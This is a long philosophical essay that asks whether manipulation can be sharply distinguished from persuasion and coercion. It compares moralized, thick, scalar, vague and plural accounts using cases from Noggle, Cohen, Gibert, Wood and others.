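# Is There a Line Between Manipulation and Persuasion? Moralized, Scalar and Family-Resemblance Views of Manipulation

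## The search for a definition of manipulation and four separate doubts about it

Manipulation is a way one person influences another's beliefs, feelings or choices, and people commonly contrast it with rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion gives someone reasons they can assess, while coercion uses force or a threat that nobody could reasonably expect them to resist. Medical ethicists care about manipulation because a patient whose doctor has manipulated her may not have validly consented to treatment. Critics also accuse advertisers and online platforms of manipulation, as well as governments that "nudge" citizens by arranging choices to steer them towards the option the government thinks better. The word is in everyday use and most people can give examples, but its exact meaning is disputed, and a substantial minority of philosophers doubt that anyone can define it.

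A pair of invented people, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), gives an idea of the difficulty. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He has tried giving her reasons, without success, and he is unwilling to use force. Ten tactics remain open to him, among them these:

- He can make Tonya feel guilty about what she prefers (a guilt trip).
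- He can nag her continually.
- He can exaggerate the advantages of his option and the drawbacks of hers.
- He can make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting).
- He can let her know that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship if she goes ahead (emotional blackmail).

People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common. Exaggeration gives Tonya a false picture of her options. Nagging does not mislead her, since she knows what Irving wants and how he is trying to get it. Gaslighting damages her judgement, whereas a threat to sulk leaves her judgement intact but makes one of her choices less appealing.

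The philosopher Robert Noggle raised the same puzzle with different examples in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). They were a swindler who poses as a police officer to get at a woman's savings, Iago working on Othello's jealousy, an adult who sulks until his friend gives in, and the students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner. The students reportedly paid attention to Skinner only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. Noggle thought that all of these were manipulation and asked what, if anything, they had in common. He accepted that some readers would not share his intuition, and said they could treat "manipulation" as a technical term for whatever the cases turned out to share.

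Noggle's puzzle belongs to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the identification question of which forms of influence are manipulative. The evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. Two people can agree that Irving manipulated Tonya into seeing a doctor and still disagree about whether he did anything wrong. But an answer to one question limits the possible answers to the other. Suppose someone defines manipulation as all influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and also holds that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. Then, coercion aside, rational persuasion is the only permissible form of influence, and even a friendly smile at a clerk is wrong. Few people would accept that, so either the definition or the moral claim has to change.

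### Three families of definition

Most philosophers who have tried to answer the identification question have used what Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, describe as the method of cases. A philosopher proposes conditions that are individually necessary (every instance of manipulation meets them) and jointly sufficient (whatever meets them all is manipulation). Others then look for a real or imagined case that the conditions misclassify. The proposals fall roughly into three families.

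On one view, manipulation bypasses or undermines the target's reason. Subliminal advertising, as people commonly and probably wrongly imagine it, fits this view well. A hidden message to drink Coke changes what a viewer does without any deliberation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, challenges the view with a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin. Jacques believes that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James has manipulated him, although nothing went wrong with Jacques's reasoning.

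A second family treats manipulation as trickery. Its members start from deception and widen it, so that a manipulator may induce a false belief but may also induce an unfitting emotion or draw attention to something irrelevant. In Noggle's version, manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Iago is the model case, since he feeds Othello red herrings and then inflames a jealousy that rests on them. Nagging is the awkward one. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the parent who finally buys it need not have acquired a single false belief. (Noggle has since argued that people who give in to such pressure also make a mistake, by acting against their own better judgement.)

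The remaining family of accounts is based on pressure. If rational persuasion exerts no pressure and coercion exerts the most, manipulation might be the pressure in between. In their 1986 book on informed consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it because refusing the doctor would be awkward and difficult. The idea of pressure fits this case well, but it does not cover a person who reads out a list of options with her favourite first, knowing that order affects choice. She puts no pressure on anyone, yet Cohen counts this as manipulation too. Most writers in this family, however, claim only that non-coercive pressure is enough for manipulation, and leave room for other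 forms.

It is not obvious what these failures show. Cohen suspects that no definition will work, but he concedes that a counterexample does not refute a definition of a social phenomenon outright, because some vagueness is to be expected. A definition of "tall" would also leave some cases undecided, and nobody concludes from this that "tall" is a moral term or that there are two kinds of tallness.

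### Moralized, scalar, vague and plural

Someone who denies that there is a line between manipulation and persuasion may mean that the concept of manipulation is moralized, scalar, vague, or plural (it names no single kind of thing). Writers often conflate these claims, but they are logically independent, as we can see from ordinary words.

A moralized concept applies only where a moral judgement already holds. The usual example is "murder", understood as wrongful killing, so a killing that turns out to have been justified was not a murder, even if it was deliberate. Murder is not scalar, since one murder may be worse than another without being more of a murder. A thick concept such as "selfish" is also evaluative, but it has more descriptive content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, not just any bad act can count as selfish.

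"Tall" is scalar, because people can be more or less tall, and it carries no moral judgement. It is also vague, meaning it has borderline cases. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 cm is tall, whereas "taller than 173 cm" is precise.

Each property can occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse because "tall" has both. Being overdue comes in degrees, since a library book can be a day or a year late, but the due date marks exactly which books are overdue. For the reverse case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* has a riddle about whether you decapitate a two-headed man by cutting off one of his heads. Nobody can say, and more careful measurement would not help, because speakers never had to settle whether "decapitate" means removing a head or leaving someone without one.

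The riddle shows that a word can be vague about which features count and how to weigh them, as well as about how much of a feature is needed. The philosopher William Alston used the term "combinatorial vagueness" for one form of this, in which several conditions bear on whether a word applies but no one can say exactly which combinations are enough.

"Jade" is the standard example of a plural term. Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, notes that the word seemed to name one natural kind until the 1860s, and that it now applies to two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. "Jade" is not a moral term, and one piece of jadeite is not more jade than another. Covering two minerals does not make the word vague, since a stone can definitely be one of them. "Tall" is vague but not plural, because it concerns only height.

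All four doubts can arise from Irving's tactics. The guilt trip suggests that the concept is moralized, because if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulative. Exaggeration ranges from a slightly rosy description to a grotesque one, which suggests that manipulation comes in degrees. Two hundred reminders are nagging and one is not, but nobody can say at which reminder nagging begins, as is typical of vague words. Gaslighting and sulking are so different that they suggest "manipulation" covers more than one thing. Each observation supports one doubt but gives little support to the others.

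Even the support it does give may be weaker than it looks, because a defender of the trickery view can explain the guilt trip without treating "manipulation" as a word like "murder". Guilt is a fitting response to a seriously immoral plan, so Irving does not induce a faulty emotion by arousing it. On this explanation, whether Irving manipulated Tonya depends partly on whether her plan is immoral, but not on whether he acted wrongly.

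### What the absence of a boundary would amount to

If the concept of manipulation is fully moralized, there might be a sharp boundary, but nobody could draw it in purely descriptive terms. Two acts could be alike in method, openness and strength of effect, yet fall on opposite sides because circumstances justified only one of them. Studying the psychology of influence more closely would therefore not be enough to locate the line without a view about which influences are wrong.

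If manipulation is scalar, the question becomes how manipulative an act is rather than whether it is manipulative. There could still be a boundary, since a book can be more or less overdue even though a due date separates overdue books from the rest. To conclude that there is no such boundary, one must also claim that no point on the scale is special, so that any cut-off is one somebody chooses for a purpose, much as a government sets a speed limit.

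A vague concept has clear cases on both sides and unclear cases between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes two kinds of borderline case. A case is a relative borderline case if one means of finding out fails to settle it but another would succeed, and an absolute borderline case if no possible inquiry would settle it. An observer who cannot tell whether Irving believes his own exaggerations faces a relative borderline case, since Irving's diary might settle the matter. An absolute borderline case would remain unclear even after the observer had learned everything about Irving, Tonya and what passed between them. Only absolute borderline cases show that the concept itself is vague, and we cannot tell from observers' disagreement which kind they are facing. Just as nobody can say exactly when twilight begins, nobody can say exactly where the unclear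 cases begin and end.

A plural concept may have several sharp boundaries, say one around trickery and another around pressure, but it would have no single underlying feature that explains why both share a name. Jongepier and Klenk point out that if manipulative acts have no common element, no single moral reason can count against all of them, and we would have to judge each variety separately. Sulking to get your way might always be bad while comforting a friend is fine, though both are arguably manipulative. The argument seems right as long as the missing element is a descriptive one. Someone who holds the moralized view would answer that all manipulative acts are alike in being wrong, but would still need to explain what makes each variety wrong.

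### Doing without a definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides philosophers who have given up on defining manipulation into principled and pragmatic non-definitionalists. Principled non-definitionalists hold that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can capture the concept. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation has to do with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness, playing on non-rational impulses and other features, none of which is necessary or sufficient on its own. She took this to be combinatorial vagueness in Alston's sense. Cohen is also a principled non-definitionalist, since he thinks that instances of manipulation resemble paradigm cases to varying degrees.

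Most of the four doubts are compatible with defining manipulation. "Wrongful influence other than coercion" is a moralized definition. Someone who thought the concept plural could define it as "trickery or pressure", and someone who thought it scalar could define it as "more pressure than rational persuasion and less than coercion". Ordinary vagueness about a threshold doesn't rule out a definition either. "Many grains piled up" is a fair definition of "heap", and it is about as vague as the word it defines. The real threat to definition is combinatorial vagueness, which makes it unclear which conditions to list. The record of failed definitions is some evidence for this kind of vagueness, but weaker evidence than an argument that every list must fail. That record also consists largely of philosophers' own intuitions about cases, which, as Jongepier and Klenk warn, may be peculiar to philosophers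 from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

Pragmatic non-definitionalists are more modest: they are sceptical or agnostic about whether a definition exists and propose ways of working without one. Sophie Gibert argues that philosophers can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. For many purposes in applied ethics, Anne Barnhill recommends isolating the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable. Studying something without a definition is not unusual. Geologists study mountains although nobody has a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mountain, a comparison that Jongepier and Klenk borrow from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell.

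Barnhill's advice suits an argument about a particular advertisement or nudge, where the parties can name the feature they object to and drop the word "manipulation". It is harder to follow when writing a general rule, because people must know in advance what the rule covers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition could capture the ordinary concept, but he proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation. He argues that an approximate definition is enough for that purpose, as long as it picks out the forms that governments ought to regulate.

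## The view that calling influence manipulative already judges it wrong

Sunstein lets a judgement about what governments ought to regulate guide his choice of definition. A moralized definition goes further by including a moral judgement in the meaning of the word. The simplest version is "wrongful influence other than coercion", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states but does not endorse. On this definition, nobody could establish that Irving manipulated Tonya without also establishing that he acted wrongly.

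Few philosophers favour such definitions. Claudia Mills came close in 1995, when she said she preferred to reserve the word for a subset of morally problematic actions. But she also described what sets those actions apart, holding that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. A definition does seem to need some description of this sort. Suppose a man keeps pressing sound arguments on a friend who has every right to decide for herself and has asked him to stop. He influences her wrongly and without coercion, yet he does not seem to manipulate her. Bribing a judge is also wrongful influence, but most people would not call it manipulation. The moralized view is therefore more plausible as the claim that manipulation is wrongful influence of a particular kind.

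### Thick concepts and faulty states of mind

Jongepier and Klenk discuss a milder idea, that manipulation is a thick concept. On this view, calling an influence manipulative both describes how it works and counts that against it. They point out that manipulation could be bad by definition and still sometimes be permissible, because its badness might be only pro tanto. A pro tanto wrong always counts against an act, but weightier considerations can justify the act overall, as when someone breaks a promise in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital.

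Other definitions rely on standards that are not moral, such as the ideals in Noggle's 1996 definition. Anne Barnhill's 2014 version adds that the target typically falls short of these ideals in ways that are not in her self-interest. The ideals are norms, since they concern how a belief or an emotion ought to be, but holding a false belief is not immoral. Even deliberately giving someone a false belief may be right.

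A definition of this kind can also classify influence as non-manipulative when we judge it wrong. Noggle measured manipulation against the influencer's own ideals, so a sincere influencer does not manipulate even if his ideals are mistaken. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group because he sincerely believes that she ought to feel afraid. Since he is moving her emotions towards what he takes to be their ideal state, he has not manipulated her by Noggle's test, although his behaviour is despicable. Werner finds this result implausible and argues that the account cannot give acceptable results while remaining neutral about whether the influencer's ideals are valid. A defender of the moralized view might see the case as evidence that we call influence manipulative because we condemn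 it.

### The case for a moral verdict

The best evidence for the moralized view comes from cases where the influence seems to work the same way and only our approval changes. Irving's guilt trip, for example, may stop looking manipulative once we learn that Tonya's plan is seriously immoral. Wearing a suit to a job interview is another example. The suit is almost no evidence of what the applicant is like on other days, so it influences the interviewer without giving a good reason, but Cohen observes that we would not normally call this manipulative. Wearing whatever one felt like that morning would be silly and perhaps disrespectful, so we call wearing the suit "dressing appropriately".

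Even within his own chapter, Cohen labels similar acts differently. He opens with an ordinary morning full of manipulations, including choosing clothes to impress potential collaborators and giving a grumpy landlord a big smile. Some pages later, he uses smiling at a clerk and dressing up for an interview as examples of influence that is normally not manipulative. He does not contradict himself, because he allows that such acts may be manipulative under certain descriptions. But the acts hardly differ between the two passages. He presents them first as techniques for working on people and later as good manners, and a defender of the moralized view would expect the label to follow that change.

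Comforting people shows the same pattern. Friends constantly try to cheer each other up, and usually nobody objects. According to *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a conference paper on the attempts people do object to, we call these manipulative "to name rather than pinpoint the problem". If that is right, we already disapprove of them when we call them manipulative, and we use the word to express that disapproval.

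The moralized view would also explain why other definitions fail as they do. If manipulation is non-rational influence, then graphic pictures of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet are manipulative even if smokers learn nothing new from them, and so are many appeals to imagine how you would feel in another person's place. Counting some appeals to emotion as rational would require us to say which ones, and that is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer. If people sort influences by whether they approve of them, there may be no descriptive feature for philosophers to find.

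These cases are not conclusive, because they differ in more than whether people approve of the influence. Interviewers expect applicants to dress up and can allow for it, so expectation rather than approval may explain why the suit isn't called manipulative. But expectation cannot be the whole explanation, since car buyers expect a salesman to tell them that the price is good only until tonight, and many would still call that manipulative. The philosophical cases can show only that moral disapproval could change how people use the word, and psychologists have tested experimentally whether it does.

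### Moralized accounts of coercion

Philosophers who study coercion have faced the same choice, and some prominent ones have favored the moralized option. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" distinguishes threats, which make someone worse off for refusing, from offers, which make someone better off for accepting. This distinction requires a baseline for "worse" and "better". Suppose a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used both baselines and held that, when they diverge, the one the recipient prefers applies. The slave prefers the moral baseline, so the proposal is a threat.

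Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* gives morality a larger role. In his view, a proposal is coercive only if it leaves the recipient no reasonable alternative and the proposer has no right to make it. A prosecutor who offers a plea bargain may put a defendant under enormous pressure, but she does not coerce him by proposing to drop the more serious charge if she is entitled to bring it.

A moral baseline seems to help with some of Irving's tactics. Suppose he tells Tonya that he will end their friendship if she goes ahead with her plan. This looks like emotional blackmail if she plans to take a job in another town, but like a fair warning if she plans to defraud his sister. The difference seems to be that Irving may reasonably refuse to stay friends with someone who robs his family, but not with someone who moves away.

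The comparison supports only part of the moralized view, though. A baseline sets what Tonya can reasonably expect from Irving, but it doesn't settle whether he acted wrongly overall. He might threaten her with something he has no right to threaten and still be justified because lives are at stake. Also, not all philosophers accept that coercion needs a moral baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* argues that we can explain coercion without a moralized analysis if we attend to the coercer and the power he draws on.

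### The disentangling argument

John McDowell's work on thick concepts around 1980 offers a deeper argument for building evaluation into the concept of manipulation. McDowell opposed the view that a word like "courageous" has two separable parts, a description and a favourable attitude. If it did, an outsider could learn the description alone and pick out courageous acts without understanding why anyone admires them. McDowell doubted that this was always possible, because the acts a community calls courageous may have nothing in common that someone could notice without grasping the point of admiring them. An outsider with a long list of past examples would then not know how to extend it to a new case. Philosophers call such a concept shapeless at the descriptive level.

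We can put "manipulative" to the same test. The outsider could be shown a list that classes exaggeration, nagging and gaslighting as manipulative, and smiles, interview suits and pictures of diseased lungs as not. If he had no idea why anyone objects to the first group, he probably could not place the next example correctly. Some writers on AI have similarly argued that a machine would need human values to recognise manipulation. But even if the outsider fails, McDowell's argument shows only that he must understand what people find objectionable about manipulation, not that every instance is wrong. It therefore supports the thick view better than the fully moralized one.

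One way to resist the argument is Simon Blackburn's reply to McDowell that a class of things can be shapeless merely because our reactions are complicated. The things people find funny may have nothing in common except that people laugh at them, yet we can still distinguish the joke from the laughter. Similarly, the influences we resent could have little else in common, even though the resentment is distinct from the influence.

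Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka accepted in 2009 that an outsider might be unable to apply a thick concept, but denied that this makes the concept unanalysable. They suggested that the descriptive part of many thick concepts is only partly specified. Roughly, such a word says that something is good or bad because of properties of a certain general type, without saying which properties. Manipulation might then be analysed as "influence that is wrong because of something about how it works on the target's mind". Applying this definition requires judging what makes influence wrong, which would explain the outsider's difficulty. The definition also excludes the bribed judge and the man with unwelcome arguments, since the bribe is wrong because it corrupts an office, and the man is wrong because he refuses to stop. This is probably the best formulation of a moralized definition, though it omits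 the most interesting part, which is what makes some ways of working on a person's mind wrong.

Pekka Väyrynen has questioned whether the evaluation is part of the meaning of thick words such as "lewd". People who reject prudish sexual standards tend to avoid the word, even to deny that a show was lewd. Väyrynen takes this as a sign that speakers convey the condemnation by using the word and do not assert it as part of the word's literal meaning. A comparison with "murder" suggests that something similar could be true of "manipulate". "He murdered her, and rightly so" sounds like a contradiction, whereas "he manipulated her, and rightly so" sounds like a claim that needs defending.

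A concept may also be shapeless for reasons unrelated to evaluation, as the example of jade suggests. If manipulation is two different things, or if its instances share only a family resemblance, that would explain why an outsider could not find a single pattern.

### Wood's objection from explanation

Allen Wood's main argument against moralized definitions is that they would make the word "manipulation" less useful in moral argument. He thinks moral argument should identify facts about a situation that give us reasons to condemn or approve something, and that words like "manipulation", "coercion" and "exploitation" are most useful when they refer to such facts. Jongepier and Klenk illustrate the point with an example in which someone asks what is morally wrong with a social media platform, and a critic answers that it is manipulative. If "manipulative" means "wrongfully influencing", this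 answer is less informative than it seems, since it amounts to little more than saying that the platform is wrong because it influences people wrongly.

In *Exploitation*, Wood (1995) had already used the approach he recommends. He defined exploiting someone as making use of her by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which an observer could establish without a moral verdict. He then explained why we usually object to exploitation by adding a separate moral belief, that such treatment is degrading. *On the concept of political manipulation* likewise defines manipulation in politics before judging it. It calls its conception non-moralized, arguing that we need to understand what manipulation is before we can assess its place in political life.

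The objection is strong against defining manipulation as "wrongful influence other than coercion", but weaker against treating it as a thick concept. "It was wrong because it was cruel" is a good explanation, even though "cruel" is not a neutral word, because it tells us that the wrong consisted in making someone suffer. Similarly, a critic who calls a platform manipulative is pointing to how it affects its users' choices, rather than to its treatment of their data or its working conditions. Jongepier and Klenk grant that this descriptive information would remain, but they think the normative part of the explanation would be superfluous.

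A defender of the moralized view could also deny that calling influence manipulative was ever a very good explanation of why it is wrong. When people say that a platform is manipulative, we naturally ask what it does. We might learn that it hides the button for cancelling a subscription, and then the word "manipulative" adds little. This response somewhat weakens the moralized view, however, because it concedes that facts like this one, rather than the word, explain the wrong.

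### Manipulation that people approve of

If manipulation is wrongful by definition, there should be no cases that we both approve of and call manipulation. Wood offered such a case, in which a politician skilfully manipulates a heckler at a rally into silence instead of having security guards drag him out. We might well applaud the politician. Patricia Greenspan notes that popular books often recommend manipulation as a skill for managing people. Her own example is Tom Sawyer, who gets his friends to whitewash a fence for him and even to pay him for the chance. They are not harmed, and they are not in the usual sense misled about what they are doing.

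Those who think manipulation is always pro tanto wrong can accept the heckler case by saying that we applaud the politician for choosing the milder of two objectionable methods. We can test this by asking whether a good argument would have been a better answer to the heckler. If so, there may be something regrettable about the manipulation, although the audience's interest in hearing an answer would also explain why we prefer the argument.

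In the Stanford Encyclopedia's case, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. What he does seems both justified and manipulative. Anyone who defines manipulation as influence that is wrong all things considered has to reject one of those judgements. A defender of the weaker definition, "influence that is pro tanto wrong", can accept both by saying that the lives Irving saved outweigh the wrong. On this reading, Irving still ought to have used an honest method if one would have worked equally well. By contrast, circumstances can completely cancel a merely prima facie wrong, in which case Irving would have no moral reason to prefer the honest method.

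The terrorist case also creates a problem for the argument from guilt trips. Tonya's plan to let a bomb explode is far worse than any ordinary immoral plan, and we approve of Irving's influence far more strongly. If approval stopped influence from counting as manipulation, Irving's influence should not count. Yet whether he manipulates Tonya seems to depend on how he influences her. If he makes her feel guilty about the people she is going to kill, her guilt fits the facts, and it is doubtful that he has manipulated her. If he plays on her vanity or convinces her that her friends have betrayed her, he has manipulated her and was right to. Noggle's early definition gives both results as long as Irving shares our view of which emotions fit. A moralized definition has difficulty separating the two acts, since both are justified and save the same lives.

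Drama and games are harder cases for the view that manipulation is always somewhat wrong. A playwright works on the feelings of an audience, and a card player misleads his opponents about his hand, but neither seems to need an excuse. Marcia Baron's position allows for this, because she holds that some settings cancel the presumption against manipulation. Where the presumption stands, she takes the wrong to be pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. Someone with a moralized definition cannot adopt her position, because it allows for manipulation that is not wrong at all.

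Neutral uses in science are weaker evidence against the moralized view. An experimenter manipulates variables and a pilot manipulates the controls, but these uses belong to an older sense of the word, "handling", from the Latin for "hand". The moralized view concerns only the interpersonal sense. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues do use "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for influencing other people. But researchers often give ordinary words technical meanings, so their usage is limited evidence of what the word means when one friend accuses another of manipulation.

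### Cohen on harmless manipulation

A more general challenge is that manipulation might not even typically be bad. Cohen's *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* argues for this in two steps. First, he says that none of the features that could make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case, and concludes that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong. Then he argues that it is not inherently bad either, because it is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would fail or backfire. His book gives examples from an ordinary morning. A father tells his small daughter, who will not take off her pyjamas, that dressing faster than him would show she is truly grown up. A man running late dramatizes the reason in a message to a colleague because he knows she might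 feel disrespected.

The first step is not conclusive on its own. Every instance of manipulation could be wrong in some way even if different instances were wrong in different ways, just as every crime breaks some law but not all crimes break the same one. Cohen therefore needs cases of manipulation with no wrong-making feature. The father's case may be one, but the man who dramatizes his delay is misleading his colleague, even if he does it kindly.

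The second step depends on how widely we use the word. If a challenge to a child and a tactful exaggeration are manipulation, then much manipulation is harmless. But the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that people usually call an influence manipulation partly to cast it in a bad light. A defender of the moralized view can say that Cohen has widened the concept to include innocent influences. Cohen can reply that the methods are the same as in the bad cases, and that only prejudice keeps us from using the same name. More examples of this kind won't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether they count as manipulation.

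*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons for the opposite conclusion. The first is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second is that it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who probably know less about their lives. The second reason is persuasive against governments and companies that deal with strangers, but it has little force against the father, who knows better than his daughter when they have to leave the house.

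### Gibert's Reductive View

Sophie Gibert also believes that much manipulation is innocent, and uses this to explain why the rest is wrong. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), she says that most philosophers try to explain the wrong in non-moral terms, usually by saying that manipulation worsens or gets around the target's reasoning. On her own Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right that the target has against interference.

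Her evidence is a set of cases in which the target reasons worse but, as she sees it, nobody does anything even pro tanto wrong:

- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, so that a sweater will seem cheap by comparison.
- A lawyer chooses a charismatic expert witness, who is also a family man, to win over the jury.
- A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, so that he will take foolish risks.

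By contrast, Gibert thinks it is wrong for a negotiator to bring up sensitive information about the other party to make him too ashamed to bargain well.

The Reductive View is not a moralized definition. Gibert counts the saleswoman and the basketball player as manipulators, though she holds that they do nothing wrong and infringe nobody's rights. If she is right that they do nothing wrong, a definition that made manipulation wrongful would exclude them. Her theory answers the evaluation question by asking what rights people have against interference, so it can leave the identification question open.

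Massimo Renzo, who has published a criticism of Gibert's theory, thinks that manipulation is wrong in itself because manipulators serve their own ends by using the target's capacity to act on reasons. Parmer replies at greater length in an unpublished manuscript, *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024). Parmer defends the claim that manipulation is wrong by default, meaning that it is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the wrong.

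Parmer first points out that people often object to someone's behaviour simply because it was manipulative. If Gibert is right, this is never the real objection, and she needs to explain why so many people think it is. Parmer illustrates the difficulty with an example from Gibert's paper. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue is not interested. Gibert explains the wrong by saying that Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc because she offers no general theory of such rights, and he doubts that any theory could forbid misleading people while permitting manipulating them. That charge seems overstated, since many people believe in a right not to be misled for reasons unrelated to manipulation. His request for an explanation of ordinary complaints is fairer.

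Parmer also disputes Gibert's cases. Some writers on negotiation object even to doing someone a small favour so that he will feel indebted when the bargaining starts. American judges may exclude relevant evidence that is likely to mislead a jury, and American football has penalties for unsportsmanlike conduct. These examples show that people disagree about manipulation in competitive settings, but we can infer little about a truthful, charming expert from rules against misleading evidence.

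Parmer's best argument is that an act allowed within an activity may still be wrong outside it. Knocking someone out is wrong by default, but boxers may do it because they have agreed to box. Similarly, basketball players may have given up their claim against being psyched out. Gibert objects that if negotiators had given up their claim against having their reasoning made worse, then using a negotiator's shameful secrets against him would be acceptable too. Parmer answers that people can give up one right and keep others. If I let you into my house, you are not trespassing, but you still may not break down the door. Likewise, the negotiator can still complain that his privacy has been violated.

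This answer works well for sports, where the players know the rules and choose to take part. Parmer also gives it for sales, where it is less convincing because a customer who walks into a shop for a sweater has not obviously joined a contest. If he still has his claim against manipulation, Parmer would have to accept that the saleswoman who took him past the suits wronged him a little.

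## The view that manipulation is a matter of degree between persuasion and coercion

Many writers think manipulation comes in degrees. If the saleswoman who led her customer past the suits wronged him a little, that may be because she manipulated him a little. The best-known version of this view places manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion and coercion. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* traces this "continuum model" to debates about advertising and medical treatment, and to the work of Tom Beauchamp and his colleagues in the 1980s.

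### The scale of pressure

Faden, Beauchamp and King argued that some influence lies between persuasion and coercion, and they called it manipulation. In their example, a patient takes a drug to avoid upsetting his doctor. He acts under "a heavy measure of control" by the doctor's role and authority (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He could refuse more easily than if the doctor had coerced him, but less easily than if the doctor had only given him reasons.

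Medical ethicists had a use for a scale of this kind. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that a patient's consent to a procedure is invalid if someone coerced him into giving it. Rational persuasion leaves consent valid, but most of the influence that worries medical ethicists is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and a scale lets them ask how much of it is compatible with valid consent. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, consider a researcher, Dr. Khan, whose recruitment strategies make people more likely to join a study. The strategies involve neither coercion nor undue inducement (roughly, an offer tempting enough to distort someone's judgement), and the paper asks how much manipulation is acceptable.

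The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a longer scale, which he called a "spectrum of force". It starts with compulsion proper, as when someone moves your body, and runs down through compulsive pressure and two grades of coercion to manipulation and then persuasion. It continues past persuasion to enticement and finally simple requests. Feinberg wanted to separate forcing someone to act from merely getting them to act, and he put the line somewhere around manipulation and persuasion, so some manipulation may count as force.

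These writers measure different things. Feinberg's scale measures force, while Faden and her colleagues wrote of control. Marcia Baron, whom Cohen quotes, says that manipulative threats differ from coercive ones mainly in how resistible they are. Others speak of pressure, which we can understand as how much worse the influencer makes refusing. A doctor's frown puts the same slight pressure on every patient, but a timid patient may find it much harder to resist than a stubborn one. Control differs from both pressure and resistibility, because someone can steer a choice without making any option worse.

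### Cohen's objections and some replies

Cohen's first complaint about the scale of pressure is that it is often irrelevant. Suppose someone asks you whether Nicky is at home, and you answer that she is never home on Wednesdays. This is true, but today is not Wednesday, and you know he thinks it is. You have misled him without pressuring him, and Cohen thinks many manipulations, arguably most, are like this.

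A large-scale example is Facebook's 2012 experiment, which altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week without putting any of them under pressure to feel or write anything. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative posts themselves. Sunstein says in *Manipulation* that the experiment caused alarm because people realized that a platform could manipulate its users' feelings.

One reply is that pressure is only one form of manipulation. Most writers on pressure already believe this, but it means that falling between persuasion and coercion is not what makes influence manipulative in general. A more ambitious reply is to measure control instead of pressure, since Facebook had some control over what its users wrote. But coercion might then no longer be at the top of the scale. Sunstein points out that people who face coercion have alternatives, such as paying the fine, going to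 jail or trying to flee. If subliminal advertising worked as people imagine, its targets would have less chance to resist than a driver told to wear a seat belt.

Cohen's second objection is that the scale gives the wrong order even where pressure is involved. In his example, a gang member in an alley threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. In another version, a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the offer much harder to resist than the threat, but only the threat is coercive. Cohen regards the offer as manipulative and adds that we would normally treat your consent as valid in the rich man's case but not in the gang member's.

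The best reply is probably to distinguish pressure from attraction. The gang member makes refusing worse for you than if he had never turned up, whereas you can turn the rich man down, keep your shoes and be no worse off. If pressure is how much worse someone makes refusing for you, the threat involves a lot of it and the offer none, so the order is right after all. A defender would then have to say that the offer is not manipulative, or that it is manipulative for some other reason, such as the rich man's wish to toy with you, but neither claim seems very hard to accept.

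This reply also shows what is wrong with one account of coercion, the upper end of the scale. Kligman and Culver (1992, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia) held that coercion involves incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person not to comply. It would be unreasonable to expect someone to turn down a million dollars for a pair of shoes, so on their account the rich man would be coercing you unless we limit "incentives" to threats.

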